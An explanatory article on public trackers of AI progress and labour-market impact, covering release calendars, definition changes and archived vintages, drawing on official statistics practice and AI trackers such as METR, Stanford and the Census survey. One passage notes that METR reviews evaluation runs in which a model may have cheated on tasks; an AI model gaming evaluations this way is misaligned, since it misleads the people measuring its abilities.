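# Standing public trackers of AI progress and impact: fixed schedules, fixed definitions and archived versions

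## What a standing tracker is and the problem it addresses

A standing tracker is a public series of figures, or a dashboard of several series, whose makers have promised to keep updating it. Governments have long run such series for unemployment, prices and infectious disease. Researchers now run them for artificial intelligence (AI), hoping that people who disagree about how fast AI is advancing, or how it is affecting jobs, can at least consult the same figures.

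An ordinary study covers one period, and its researchers then move on to other work, so anyone who wants to know whether the finding still holds must repeat the analysis. For example, in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (July 2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen, staff at the US Federal Reserve, gathered public indicators of AI's capabilities, investment in AI and AI's effects on work. They attached a data file with a snapshot of the series and suggested that other researchers extend it, but did not undertake to publish updates themselves.

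The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) turned one of its own studies into a tracker. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that, after ChatGPT appeared, employment of workers at the start of their careers had fallen in the occupations whose tasks AI could most easily do. On 10 June 2026 the lab launched its AI Economic Indicators, and it now updates those employment trends every month with ADP Research, which has access to the payroll records of one in six US workers. The lab's executive director, Christie Ko, said at the launch that this was "not a one-and-done, static website". If young workers' employment in those occupations recovers, readers will be able to see it in the monthly figures, even if nobody writes a follow-up paper.

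Trackers exist for other disputed subjects too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The editors of the AI Incident Database collect reports of harms and near harms. Trackers' makers vary a good deal in how much they promise. On the page for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says only that it updates the page "periodically" and may skip some models.

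### How people keep a claim from a fair test

An impact claim is a statement about how much AI has changed something, for example that it is destroying entry-level jobs or has done nothing for productivity. Enthusiasts and sceptics both make such claims and can protect them from contrary evidence in the same ways.

The simplest way to mislead readers about a trend is to publish only when the result suits the publisher. A software company might survey its customers every few months on the hours AI saves them, and issue a press release only when the number has gone up. Each release could be accurate, but readers would get a false idea of the trend. Since the company never announced any dates, they could not know that a release was missing.

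Changing what one counts has a similar effect. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI. In another, about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work. A survey of senior leaders at firms produced an estimate of 78 percent. These figures are compatible because the surveyors asked different people different questions. But someone who quoted 18 percent one year and 41 percent the next would wrongly suggest that adoption had more than doubled.

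When a website shows only its latest figures, a correction overwrites the number people had quoted, and later nobody can show what it was. A forecast that missed the old figure may match the new one.

People also change what counts as evidence. Suppose someone predicts that AI will lift productivity and the national statistics show no gain. The forecaster can correctly answer that the gains from earlier general-purpose technologies took years to appear, and Soto and colleagues caution that the lack of a large signal by 2026 does not rule out later gains. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, find that the missing effects fit two rival views. Businesses may be absorbing AI slowly, or the economy may be in the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising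 before any gain shows up. Both views are reasonable, but unless someone says beforehand how long the early part may last, no figure in any year can count against the prediction. Sceptics can do the same when young people's employment falls in occupations exposed to AI. They can attribute the fall to interest rates, then remote work, then something else, and they may be right, but they too need to say at some point what would change their minds.

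Most claims about AI are never tested, because people forget them. Sarma and colleagues note that past predictions about AI were largely informal, with vague targets, and that nobody tracked them systematically. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 of them for a 2015 paper, they could not tell the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. A claim can also go untested if it depends on a data series that its makers quietly stop publishing.

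### Why good faith is not enough

Motivated revision means changing a measure, a past figure, a reading or a publication date because the result is unwelcome. It is hard to police because it usually looks like ordinary correction. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent and those for earlier models by less (METR, 2026). METR recorded the correction in a dated log and published an account of it, and there is no reason to doubt that the error was honest. Without the log and the account, a reader would see recent scores drop by as much as a fifth while older ones hardly moved, and could not tell the correction from a revision intended to make progress look slower.

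Even a sincere analyst can bias a series through motivated revision. An analyst who dislikes a result will look harder for mistakes in it and, since most data contain some, will often find real ones. Each correction is legitimate, but errors in the welcome results remain because nobody looked for them, so the series drifts towards what the analyst expected.

The remedies are therefore rules that honest and dishonest makers can follow equally well, and that outsiders can check without guessing at motives:

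- With a release calendar, the makers list their publication dates before they know the results.
- With a fixed definition, they write down what they count and mark the date of any change.
- With an archive, they keep every past version of the series where the public can find it.
- With a reading rule, they say before the data arrive which values will count as evidence for what.
- With a recorded claim, the person making a prediction writes it down with its date, the series that will test it and the day of the test.

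Makers who keep these commitments can still correct a figure or improve a method. Readers can see when they made the change and what the figures were before.

### Indicator, vintage, revision and break: a small example

Suppose a statistics office asks firms every month whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The percentage answering yes is an indicator, the term in official statistics for a quantity measured repeatedly because it stands for something larger, in this case the spread of AI through business. The office publishes its figures in April and again in July.

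| Published on | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 10 | 11 | 12 | – | – | – |
| 15 July | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 20 | 21 |

Each row is a vintage, the series exactly as it stood on one date. The two vintages differ for March because some firms replied late and a larger share of them were using AI. That change, from 12 to 13, is a revision. It is small, but a commentator in April saw steady growth of a point a month, while a commentator in July sees growth speeding up in March. If the office keeps only the July row, the April commentator will seem to have misread the data.

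The jump from 14 to 20 has another cause. In May the office stopped asking whether firms used AI to make their products and began asking whether they used it for anything. This is a break in series, a change of definition or method that makes the figures before and after it not comparable. Suppose the office also put the old question to some firms in June and got 16 percent. Then AI use grew by 60 percent between January and June, from 10 to 16. Anyone who compares the January and June figures in the bottom row will report that it more than doubled.

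Real series have the same problem. The Census Bureau changed the method of its business survey in late 2025, so Allen reports the growth of AI adoption, 68 percent, only for the year ending in September, before the change.

### Why AI needs this more than most subjects

Economists can ask households nearly the same employment question for decades, but people who measure AI have to keep replacing their tests. They usually use benchmarks, standard tests for AI models, which saturate when the best models pass nearly all of the test and the scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a 2020 test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent at that time, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. METR's time horizons were meant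 to have more room at the top, but METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Each replacement test breaks the series and creates an opportunity to choose a new test that favors somebody's view.

Official statistics have the opposite problem. They are stable but late. Beech (2026) reviews the US sources in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. The records that link workers to their employers over time arrive four to six months late and do not include occupations. Detailed wage figures by occupation come out once a year, about six months late, and tax data take a year or two to reach researchers. The monthly surveys are quicker but give little detail.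 For instance, it is difficult to follow a single occupation, such as computer programmers, in the household survey. Beech concludes that the federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market.

A lag of a year or two matters more when a technology changes quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that AI models' time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, tax data that are one to two years old cover people who were working with models with time horizons between a third and a tenth as long as today's.

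In September 2025 economists called for "granular and timely" data in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), Congress then attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, including job losses, and nine senators from both parties followed up with a letter to the agencies in the spring.

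Much of what the public hears about AI comes from companies that sell it. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. These cases show why readers should want to know, before they see a score, who wrote the test and which model will take it, though they don't show that the companies' models were bad.

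### The monitoring gap

In their review, Sarma and colleagues approach trackers through forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, so forecasters have to show their accuracy on nearer-term questions, which require regularly updated measurements. They argue that the field lacks "real-time indicators that would provide early warning of rapid capability gains". If very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions.

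The review would start from existing sources, such as the research group Epoch AI's regularly updated database of trends in computing power, hardware efficiency and training costs. It would add the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete, a summary of AI companies' own tests for dangerous abilities and, where possible, a measure of how far organisations rely on autonomous agents in critical work. It gives most weight to AI's role in AI research, because a sharp rise there could precede rapid gains everywhere else. The best evidence of such a rise is the companies' internal data on how many experiments agents run and for how long, how much of the companies' code they write, and how often they fail. A company has little reason to share these figures while its competitors keep theirs private, so the review asks companies to collect them now in standard formats and leave sharing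 to later agreements.

The case has limits, some of which the authors acknowledge. On the shortest timelines, events would overtake most of their agenda, though they answer that building monitoring nobody needs would be a much smaller mistake than lacking it. They are also wary of "trip wires", thresholds that would automatically trigger a government response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and none of these events changed policy dramatically. They say thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance once a system crosses them. Yet they propose in the same review that planners reconsider their longer timelines if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research. This is in effect a sensible reading rule, because it commits planners to an interpretation of the figure while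 leaving open how they should respond.

The review compares how monitoring would work on short timelines to quantitative finance, where many statistical models take in fast-moving signals and human analysts adjust the results using what they know of the context. Good analysts would probably improve the estimates. But each adjustment is also a chance to soften an unwelcome result, and a system that people adjust every week gives them many more chances than an annual report does. Unless the analysts log what they changed and keep the earlier figures, outsiders would get warnings sooner but be less able to check them.

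## Release dates fixed in advance

A software company that surveys its customers and announces only the good results does not need AI to be getting better at anything. Suppose it surveys them monthly and AI saves them the same amount of time all year, so the readings move only because different customers reply each time. Call a reading a surge if it lands in the top tenth of the values the series usually takes. Each month then has a 90 percent chance of not being a surge. If the months are independent of one another, the chance that all twelve miss is 0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times, about 28 percent. The chance of at least one surge in the year is therefore

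1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

A company that can choose which month's reading to announce will have one in the top tenth, which it can present as a surge, in almost three years out of four, even if nothing has changed. If it can wait two years, the chance rises to 92 percent. With four unrelated surveys to choose from, the chance is 99 percent within a single year. In about half of all years, a single survey would give the company a reading in the top tenth and a sceptic one in the bottom tenth.

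In practice, monthly readings are seldom independent, because high months tend to follow one another. If each reading lasted a whole quarter, a year would have four independent readings instead of twelve, and the chance of at least one surge would fall to about 34 percent. That is still more than three times the 10 percent chance if the company had to choose one month in advance.

A company with a monthly release calendar has to publish every month's figure. Surges are just as common, but readers can see them alongside ordinary readings. Readers will also notice a missing release, so the company cannot quietly hold back a bad figure until after an election or a product launch.

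### The rules for official statistics

Governments adopted release calendars after disputes over this kind of discretion. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in *Statistical Policy Directive 4*, traces the American rules to 1971, when the Nixon administration was widely criticised for how it characterised newly released unemployment figures. Congress responded by holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the OMB issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3. That directive now covers 36 statistics, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*.

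The OMB tightened the rules in its *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation of Principal Federal Economic Indicators* (1985). In the last report of each year, an agency must list the date and time of each of the next year's reports, and each release must give the date of the next. The agency may change a date only in "special, unforeseen circumstances" and must explain the change as soon as it knows of it. Monthly and quarterly figures should appear within 22 working days of the end of the period they cover. Agencies must publish at one or two fixed times of day, which prevents them from releasing unfavorable figures on a Friday evening to avoid attention. Every three years, they report to the OMB on how well they kept to the schedule.

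Under the 1985 text, government employees other than the agency's own experts also had to wait an hour after publication before commenting in public, so people could see the figures before hearing those employees' interpretations. The OMB changed the timing of that rule in a February 2024 notice, which appears in Justia's listing of federal regulatory documents, *Executive Office of the President February 15, 2024* (2024).

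The president is an exception, because the agency sends the figures to the White House as soon as they are ready. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before the monthly jobs report came out, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing the employment numbers. Traders took this as a hint that the numbers were good, and they were.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) asks for less. It set up a voluntary standard for countries that borrow on international markets after the Mexican financial crisis of 1994–95, when investors complained of late and incomplete data. Countries that sign up publish a calendar with at least approximate release dates a quarter ahead, and confirm the exact day by the end of the week before release. A small research team that could not commit to exact release times a year ahead could probably manage that.

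### Early access in Britain

A fixed release date is less useful if some people see the figures before it. Until 2017, British ministers, their advisers and other officials could see many official statistics 24 hours before the public did. The stated reason was that ministers needed a briefing before they commented. The number of people who saw the GDP figures early grew from ten or eleven in 2006–2009 to about fifty by 2015. For the unemployment figures, it was more than a hundred, according to The Independent's *Office for National Statistics ends controversial 24 hour 'pre-release' of data*.

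On 15 June 2017 the National Statistician, John Pullinger, announced that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) would end government pre-release access to its statistics, according to *The UKSA scraps government pre-release access to official statistics* (2017), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. He wrote that any benefit was "outweighed by the detriment to public trust in those statistics". The change took effect on 1 July, and the Bank of England followed later that month.

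Because the rules changed on a known day while the statistics stayed the same, economists could test whether early access had mattered. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, used five-minute prices of pound–dollar futures from 2012 to 2019 around ten regular British announcements. For each one, they calculated the surprise, the gap between the published figure and the median of professional forecasts. They then measured how far the pound had moved in the direction of the surprise before anyone outside government should have known the figure.

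Six of the ten announcements moved the pound. The ONS published four of these, covering consumer prices, retail sales, industrial production and GDP. The other two were surveys of purchasing managers by the private company IHS Markit, which gave officials no early access, so the surveys could serve as a comparison group.

Before July 2017, the pound began to move about half an hour before three of the four ONS releases, in the direction the new figures would push it. When retail sales beat forecasts by one standard deviation, the pound rose by about 0.22 percent, almost half of it before publication. On average across the three statistics, 42 percent of the price move came before publication. The pound did not move ahead of the purchasing managers' surveys.

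After the ONS ended early access, the movement before publication shrank by about 94 percent. The reaction at the moment of release grew by 32 percent, because the figures were now new to everyone. The market's reactions to the purchasing managers' surveys and to American announcements weakened over the same years, so a general change in currency trading does not explain the result. The researchers also tested for an effect of the June 2016 Brexit referendum on the pattern and found none.

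This is good but indirect evidence. The study covers only about thirty releases of each statistic after the change, and GDP showed no significant early movement even though officials had seen it early too. Nobody identified the people who traded. Skilled forecasting or private data, such as satellite images of car parks, could produce the same drift, but it is hard to see why either would have stopped doing so in the month officials lost their access. Kurov and colleagues give two reasons why people who had the figures for a day might wait until the last half hour to trade. Trading earlier would expose them to other news, and volume rises just before a release, which makes their orders easier to hide.

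Comparisons between countries suggest the same thing. The blog post *good news* (2017) describes earlier work by Kurov in which traders, in the hour before release, had priced in about half of the effect of British figures but almost none of the effect of Swedish ones. In the United States, reporters got early copies but large numbers of officials did not. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, by Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), found that prices there moved early before nine of the 20 announcements that moved markets. This early movement accounted for about 40 percent of the total price move.

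Trading on early information leaves evidence in market prices. There is much less evidence when a minister uses a day's notice to prepare a flattering explanation, and the same would be true if an AI company that supplied data to a tracker saw the result first and did the same.

### When the schedule breaks

Even strict release calendars depend on funding and on people answering surveys. The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its September jobs report on 20 November, almost seven weeks late, though it had collected the data before the shutdown. Employers keep payroll records, so the bureau could still collect October employment figures afterwards. It could not go back and interview households, so it announced in November that there would be no October unemployment rate, the first gap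 in a monthly series that began in 1948. The bureau also cancelled the October consumer price index. When the Federal Reserve set interest rates on 10 December, the latest unemployment rate it had was for September. Economists using the household survey to look for AI's effects also permanently lost that month of data.

Britain's ONS estimates unemployment from its Labour Force Survey, and by 2023 fewer than one in five of the households it approached were taking part. The problem had been building for years, but users got only a few days' notice of it. The ONS postponed the figures due in mid-October by a week, then replaced them with experimental estimates based on tax records and benefit claims. For about four months, the Bank of England had no ordinary unemployment rate, and researchers lost the breakdowns that only the survey provides. Survey-based figures returned in February 2024 with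 a warning about their quality.

Universities and volunteers can stop running their trackers. The COVID Tracking Project, which journalists and volunteers ran from the magazine *The Atlantic*, compiled American states' figures on tests, cases, hospital patients and deaths every day for a year. On 1 February 2021 its organisers announced that they would stop on 7 March, arguing that federal data had become good enough and that the work was the government's job. Users had to move to federal counts that did not always match the project's. Johns Hopkins University's dashboard, probably the most quoted source of worldwide case numbers in the pandemic, stopped on 10 March 2023. The university had announced this a month earlier, explaining that many states were reporting too rarely to support daily counts. Two months later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the official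 national case totals.

Both teams publicly announced a month ahead that updates would end, which gave users time to change sources, and they left their data online. Without the announcement, users would have spent weeks wondering whether cases had levelled off or updates had only paused.

### How punctual the AI trackers have been

Only one AI tracker has release dates fixed as precisely as a statistics office's. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which counts new claims for unemployment benefits by how exposed the claimant's occupation is to AI, launched in June 2026 with a list of seven release dates running to January 2027. The other organizations have promised at most a frequency. The Budget Lab at Yale committed to tracking AI's effects on jobs every month, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* announced in the autumn of 2025.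 Stanford Digital Economy Lab promises monthly updates of its Canaries Dashboard, which uses ADP payroll data, and its Transformation Tracker, which it describes in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, calls its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) monthly. METR has not promised a frequency.

| Tracker | Promise | What its makers had published |
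|---|---|---|
| California Policy Lab | Seven listed dates | September figures on 15 October, the listed day; October figures, due 12 November, online by 4 December |
| Yale's Budget Lab | Monthly | An update dated 15 June 2026 |
| Stanford, Canaries Dashboard | Monthly | July update presented on 22 July 2026 |
| Stanford, Transformation Tracker | Monthly | Still marked "last updated July 1" on 24 August 2026 |
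| Revelio Labs | Monthly | A September 2026 edition that compares its figures with July's |
| METR | "Periodically" | Latest entry on 13 August 2026 dated 8 May |

California's tracker is the only one whose releases readers can check against scheduled dates, and its record is good. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), who run the tracker, scheduled each release for 12 to 24 days after the end of the month it covers, sooner than American agencies are required to publish. The record has one small gap, because the lab's list of past updates begins with the July figures and so does not show when the June figures, due on 24 July, came out.

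Releasing on schedule also left the lab free to choose which numbers to put first. In the September update, it reported a modest rise in seasonally adjusted claims from highly exposed occupations, but the two unadjusted averages listed underneath had fallen by 4.4 and 9.1 percent. The October update listed seasonally adjusted averages instead. The change was probably an improvement, and the lab had marked the September averages as unadjusted in footnotes, but a reader comparing the two updates would be comparing different measures.

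Yale didn't specify release days when it promised the updates, so nobody can say whether any have been late. TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge* mentions a June update, which shows that the series was running eight months after the promise. The series also relies on the household survey, which the government failed to carry out in October 2025, so the lab could not produce one of its first monthly readings.

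Stanford's Digital Economy Lab set different update frequencies for its dashboards according to the underlying data, MeriTalk SLG reported in *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*. The Canaries Dashboard stayed on schedule in the summer, and its makers discussed the July figures at a public webinar, *Tracking AI's Impact* (2026). The Transformation Tracker seems to have missed August, or at least the first three weeks of it. Several of its twelve indicators come from national accounts that government statisticians update only quarterly or yearly, so the lab may have looked in August and found nothing new. If so, it could have updated the date and noted that no figure had changed. Revelio Labs' monthly tracker presumably skipped August too, because its September edition looks back to July.

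METR's releases instead follow those of the AI companies. It has kept a dated log since March 2025, and up to May 2026 the longest gap between entries was 72 days. By 13 August, 97 days had passed since the last entry. METR warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent ones it had not measured. It gives priority to models whose results will help assess risks from autonomous AI, and measures some others out of curiosity. METR says that once a model is public, it publishes an estimate as soon as it has one it is confident in.

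This is a reasonable policy for honest researchers, but it leaves the timing to their judgement. Surprising results get more checking, so they will appear later. If most of the surprises are in one direction, the published figures will lag behind the truth in that direction, and outsiders will not be able to tell by how much.

### Unfinished figures

Data producers will object that fixed dates force them to publish numbers they don't trust. Late replies change the totals, estimates from small samples fluctuate, and a mistake that two more days of checking would have caught ends up in the headlines.

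In the same 1985 directive, the OMB told agencies not to hold back figures by "imposing unnecessarily stringent accuracy requirements on preliminary estimates". They should publish on the scheduled day, mark each figure as preliminary or revised, and release routine corrections only on the regular schedule. If they find an unexpected error, they should explain it and release the correction as soon as they can. If their corrections keep going in the same direction, they have to find out why and remove the bias.

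The directive also has a test for when a preliminary figure is too poor to publish. An agency compares the usual correction with the usual change from one period to the next, and if corrections are relatively large, it must improve the early estimates or delay them. In California, the monthly changes that the lab reported between July and October 2026 ranged from about 1 to 9 percent. The lab calls its figures preliminary and warns that late and amended claims may alter past months. If those claims typically shift a month's total by a few tenths of a percent, the early figures are useful. If they shift it by 3 percent, many of the monthly rises and falls could change direction later, and the lab should wait. The British suspension of 2023 can be defended on similar grounds, although the ONS would have done better to announce beforehand the response rate below which it would stop publishing.

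Provisional labels help less when the figure is a headline number about a famous AI model. METR runs a model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but in practice it takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and staff have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. If METR published before that review, it might credit the model with skills it does not have, and most people who repeated the number would leave out the provisional label.

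But METR could keep to a calendar without publishing a number on every date. On a fixed day each month, it could list the notable models released since the last update and give either an estimate for each or the reason there isn't one yet. It already publishes part of such a list, so the extra work would be small. Readers could then distinguish models METR had no time to test from those whose results were taking unusually long to check.

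## Fixed definitions and breaks in a series

A tracker published on schedule can still mislead readers if its makers change what they count. A definition also includes details that a headline figure leaves out. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks, put the share of firms using AI at 18 percent in the winter of 2025–26. That figure counts firms that used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, as a share of all firms that answered the question, including those that ticked "do not know".

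A change to any of these affects the result. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure from 18 to 32 percent in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Allen puts the "do not know" answers at 10 or 11 percent, so leaving them out would raise the 18 percent to about 20. Researchers using an older Census survey left them out, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) warn in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* against comparing the two surveys without allowing for this difference.

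### The Census Bureau rewrites its question

The Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023. It asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, and 3.7 percent of firms said yes. The figure reached 5.4 percent by February 2024 and about 10 percent by September 2025. The Bureau chose the narrow wording to capture significant use. Bonney and colleagues acknowledged that the survey might miss incidental uses and firms that used AI unknowingly because a supplier had built it into their software.

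*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) points out that the Bureau was reporting AI use at 5 to 7 percent of firms while 35 to 40 percent of workers in other surveys said they used it on the job. Several early papers had taken the low figure as a sign that AI was spreading slowly through business. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that when the Bureau interviewed respondents, some thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see themselves as producers of goods or services, and others answered no and then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp publishes a rival index based on its customers' spending, and its economist, Ara Kharazian, had argued for nearly a year that the official figure was too low.

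On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and about 17 percent of firms said yes. It left the 2023–25 figures in place and started a new series. The St. Louis Fed economists concluded that the jump from 10 to 17 percent came from the new wording, which let firms report AI in marketing, administration and finance. The wording explains nearly all of the jump. The old series had been rising by 3.9 points a year, so real growth in the eight weeks between its last reading and the first new one would explain about 0.6 of the seven points.

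The two questions never ran side by side. The government shutdown stopped the survey from 6 October to 16 November 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), and it resumed with the new wording. The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compare those expectations with later use and find that adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then faster, and recently close to expectations. But firms that answered between mid-May and early October 2025 were predicting their use of AI in production, and six months later the Bureau was measuring a wider category of AI use, so nobody can score those predictions directly.

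In its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025), the Census Bureau had undertaken to allow 30 days of public comment before any substantive change to the survey. It was also preparing a one-off supplement of extra AI questions for that winter, and its plan for testing the supplement said that the core questions were unchanged and that the supplement would ask about uses beyond production. The list of updates in the Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), filed in July, does not mention new core wording either.

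If the Bureau had kept to that plan, about 117,000 firms would have answered the old question and the broader ones in the same sitting. Instead, it changed the core question on the day the supplement began. Kharazian, who supported the change, reports that a Census economist opposed it because it would mean starting over and losing the trend from 2023 to 2025.

### Splicing the old series to the new

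To compare 2023 with today, an analyst has to convert the old figures into new terms. A splice is a calculation that joins the two sides of a break into one series, and the simplest splices multiply or add. The new question gave 17 percent where the old one had given 10, so the analyst can multiply every old figure by 17/10 or add seven points to it. For September 2023 these give:

3.7 × 17/10 ≈ 6.3

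3.7 + (17 − 10) = 10.7

The new series was at 19.8 percent by May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The measured growth since 2023 depends heavily on the method.

| Treatment of the 2023 figure | September 2023 | Growth to November 2025 (17%) | Growth to May 2026 (19.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splice | 3.7% | 4.6 times | 5.4 times |
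| Multiply | 6.3% | 2.7 times | 3.1 times |
| Add | 10.7% | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

An enthusiast can ignore the break and report that adoption has more than quintupled, while a sceptic can legitimately add seven points to the earlier figures to adjust for it and report that adoption has not quite doubled.

Multiplying the old figures by a constant is correct if the old question always caught the same fraction of AI-using firms, here about 59 percent. Adding a constant is correct if the firms it missed were always the same share of all firms. In that case, 7 percent of firms in September 2023 were already using AI only in ways the old question missed, almost twice the share that reported using it. That seems too high, because the missed uses, such as drafting and marketing, became easy with chatbots, which were new then. Multiplying is probably closer, but the published series can't confirm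 this.

The size of the break also differed between industries. In Allen's figures for five large sectors, the new question raised reported use by 47 percent (10.6 percentage points) in professional services and by 159 percent (7.5 points) in manufacturing. A national factor of 1.7 would therefore be too high for professional services and too low for manufacturing. It would not be exactly right for earlier national figures, because the mix of AI-using firms has shifted since 2023.

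Bridging a break with a ratio borrowed from another survey is worse. Eurostat asks firms whether they use AI in production and whether they use it for any purpose, and across Europe the second share is about five times the first. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European relationship to the American production figure of 7 percent for early 2025 and predicted that 34 percent of firms were using AI for some purpose. With October's figure of 10 percent, the prediction was 45.4 percent. When the Bureau asked its new question, the share was 17 percent. The economists suspect that the European survey records more AI use because it lists eight specific technologies, while the Bureau asks one general question.

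Many American firms had probably not taken the old question literally. In the Bureau's supplement, production was among the business functions where firms were least likely to use AI. If a fifth of AI-using firms used it there, as in Europe, they would make up less than 4 percent of all firms, yet 10 percent had answered yes to the old question weeks earlier. Some of those answering yes were presumably marketing agencies and software companies, for which marketing or coding is the service they produce. The supplement's answers about production therefore cannot substitute for answers to the old question.

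A chart note in the 2026 presentation of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* still defines current AI use as use in producing goods or services, although the wording changed in November, as stated elsewhere on the same sheet.

### Asking both questions for a time

The better remedy is to overlap the two definitions. The Bureau could have sent the old question to a random half of each panel and the new one to the other half. In late 2025 it was getting about 20,000 responses every two weeks, so each question would have had about 10,000. In a simple random sample of that size, the standard error of the gap between a 10 percent and a 17 percent answer is about half a percentage point. Over the twelve weeks it takes to survey all six panels, the error would fall to about 0.2 points. The survey's weighting would raise these errors somewhat, but the Bureau would still know the gap to within a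 point, both nationally and for each large sector.

Splitting the sample would have lost little data, because both halves would still have answered every other question. Asking the same firms both questions would lose even less, though having just said no to one may affect how people answer the other.

A single overlap between the old and new questions measures the gap between their results at one moment. If the gap is growing, analysts still have to guess what it was in 2023. The Bureau's first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, provides some evidence. It asked about a wider set of technologies and found higher adoption than the core question did, but it also asked about the previous six months instead of two weeks, which also raises reported adoption. Keeping the old question for a tenth of the sample indefinitely would be more useful than one large overlap, because analysts could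 track the gap over time.

### How many times did Britain redefine unemployment?

Government statisticians accepted that nine changes to Britain's unemployment figures were large enough to spoil comparisons over time. They reached this conclusion after checking, for a parliamentary committee, each item on a list of 31 changes compiled by the Unemployment Unit, a campaigning research group. The Central Statistical Office's *Labour Market Trends* (1995) published their findings. People often say that British governments changed the figures about thirty times between 1979 and the mid-1990s, nearly always to make them lower, and the number comes from this list.

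Britain's headline unemployment figure was a count of people claiming unemployment-related benefits, a by-product of running the benefit system. Whenever ministers changed who had to sign on as unemployed, the figure changed too, whether or not anyone had found work.

| Date | Change | Estimated effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Claimants sign on every two weeks instead of weekly | +20,000 |
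| November 1981 | Men over 60 on a long-term benefit no longer sign on | −37,000 |
| October 1982 | Benefit claimants counted, instead of people registered at jobcentres | −190,000 |
| April–August 1983 | More men aged 60 and over no longer sign on | −162,000 |
| July 1985 | Northern Ireland's records corrected | −5,000 |
| March 1986 | Count compiled two weeks later, to leave out claims that had ended | −50,000 |
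| September 1988 | Most 16- and 17-year-olds lose the right to claim | −90,000 |
| July 1989 | Redundant miners no longer sign on | −15,500 |
| February 1994 | Northern Ireland joins the national computer system | −1,500 |

Eight of the nine changes lowered the count. Together, the nine reduced it by a net total of about 530,000, though this is a rough figure because the effects fell in different years. If each change had been as likely to raise the count as to lower it, the chance of at least eight reductions in nine would be about 2 percent. But most of the large reductions followed from ministers' decisions about benefits, which mostly removed people from the rolls, so the statisticians did not choose the direction.

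The official statisticians dismissed the other changes on the list for various reasons. The Unit had counted the October 1979 change twice, once for the rise and once for the adjustment that removed it. It had also counted up to 495,000 people on government training schemes, whom no government had ever classed as unemployed. Their case was weaker on the Restart programme of 1986, which came with stricter tests of whether claimants were available for work. The Unit thought the programme had removed 200,000 to 300,000 people from the count. Radical Statistics, a group of statisticians critical of official figures, put the effect of the tests at 95,000 after a year and 120,000 after two.

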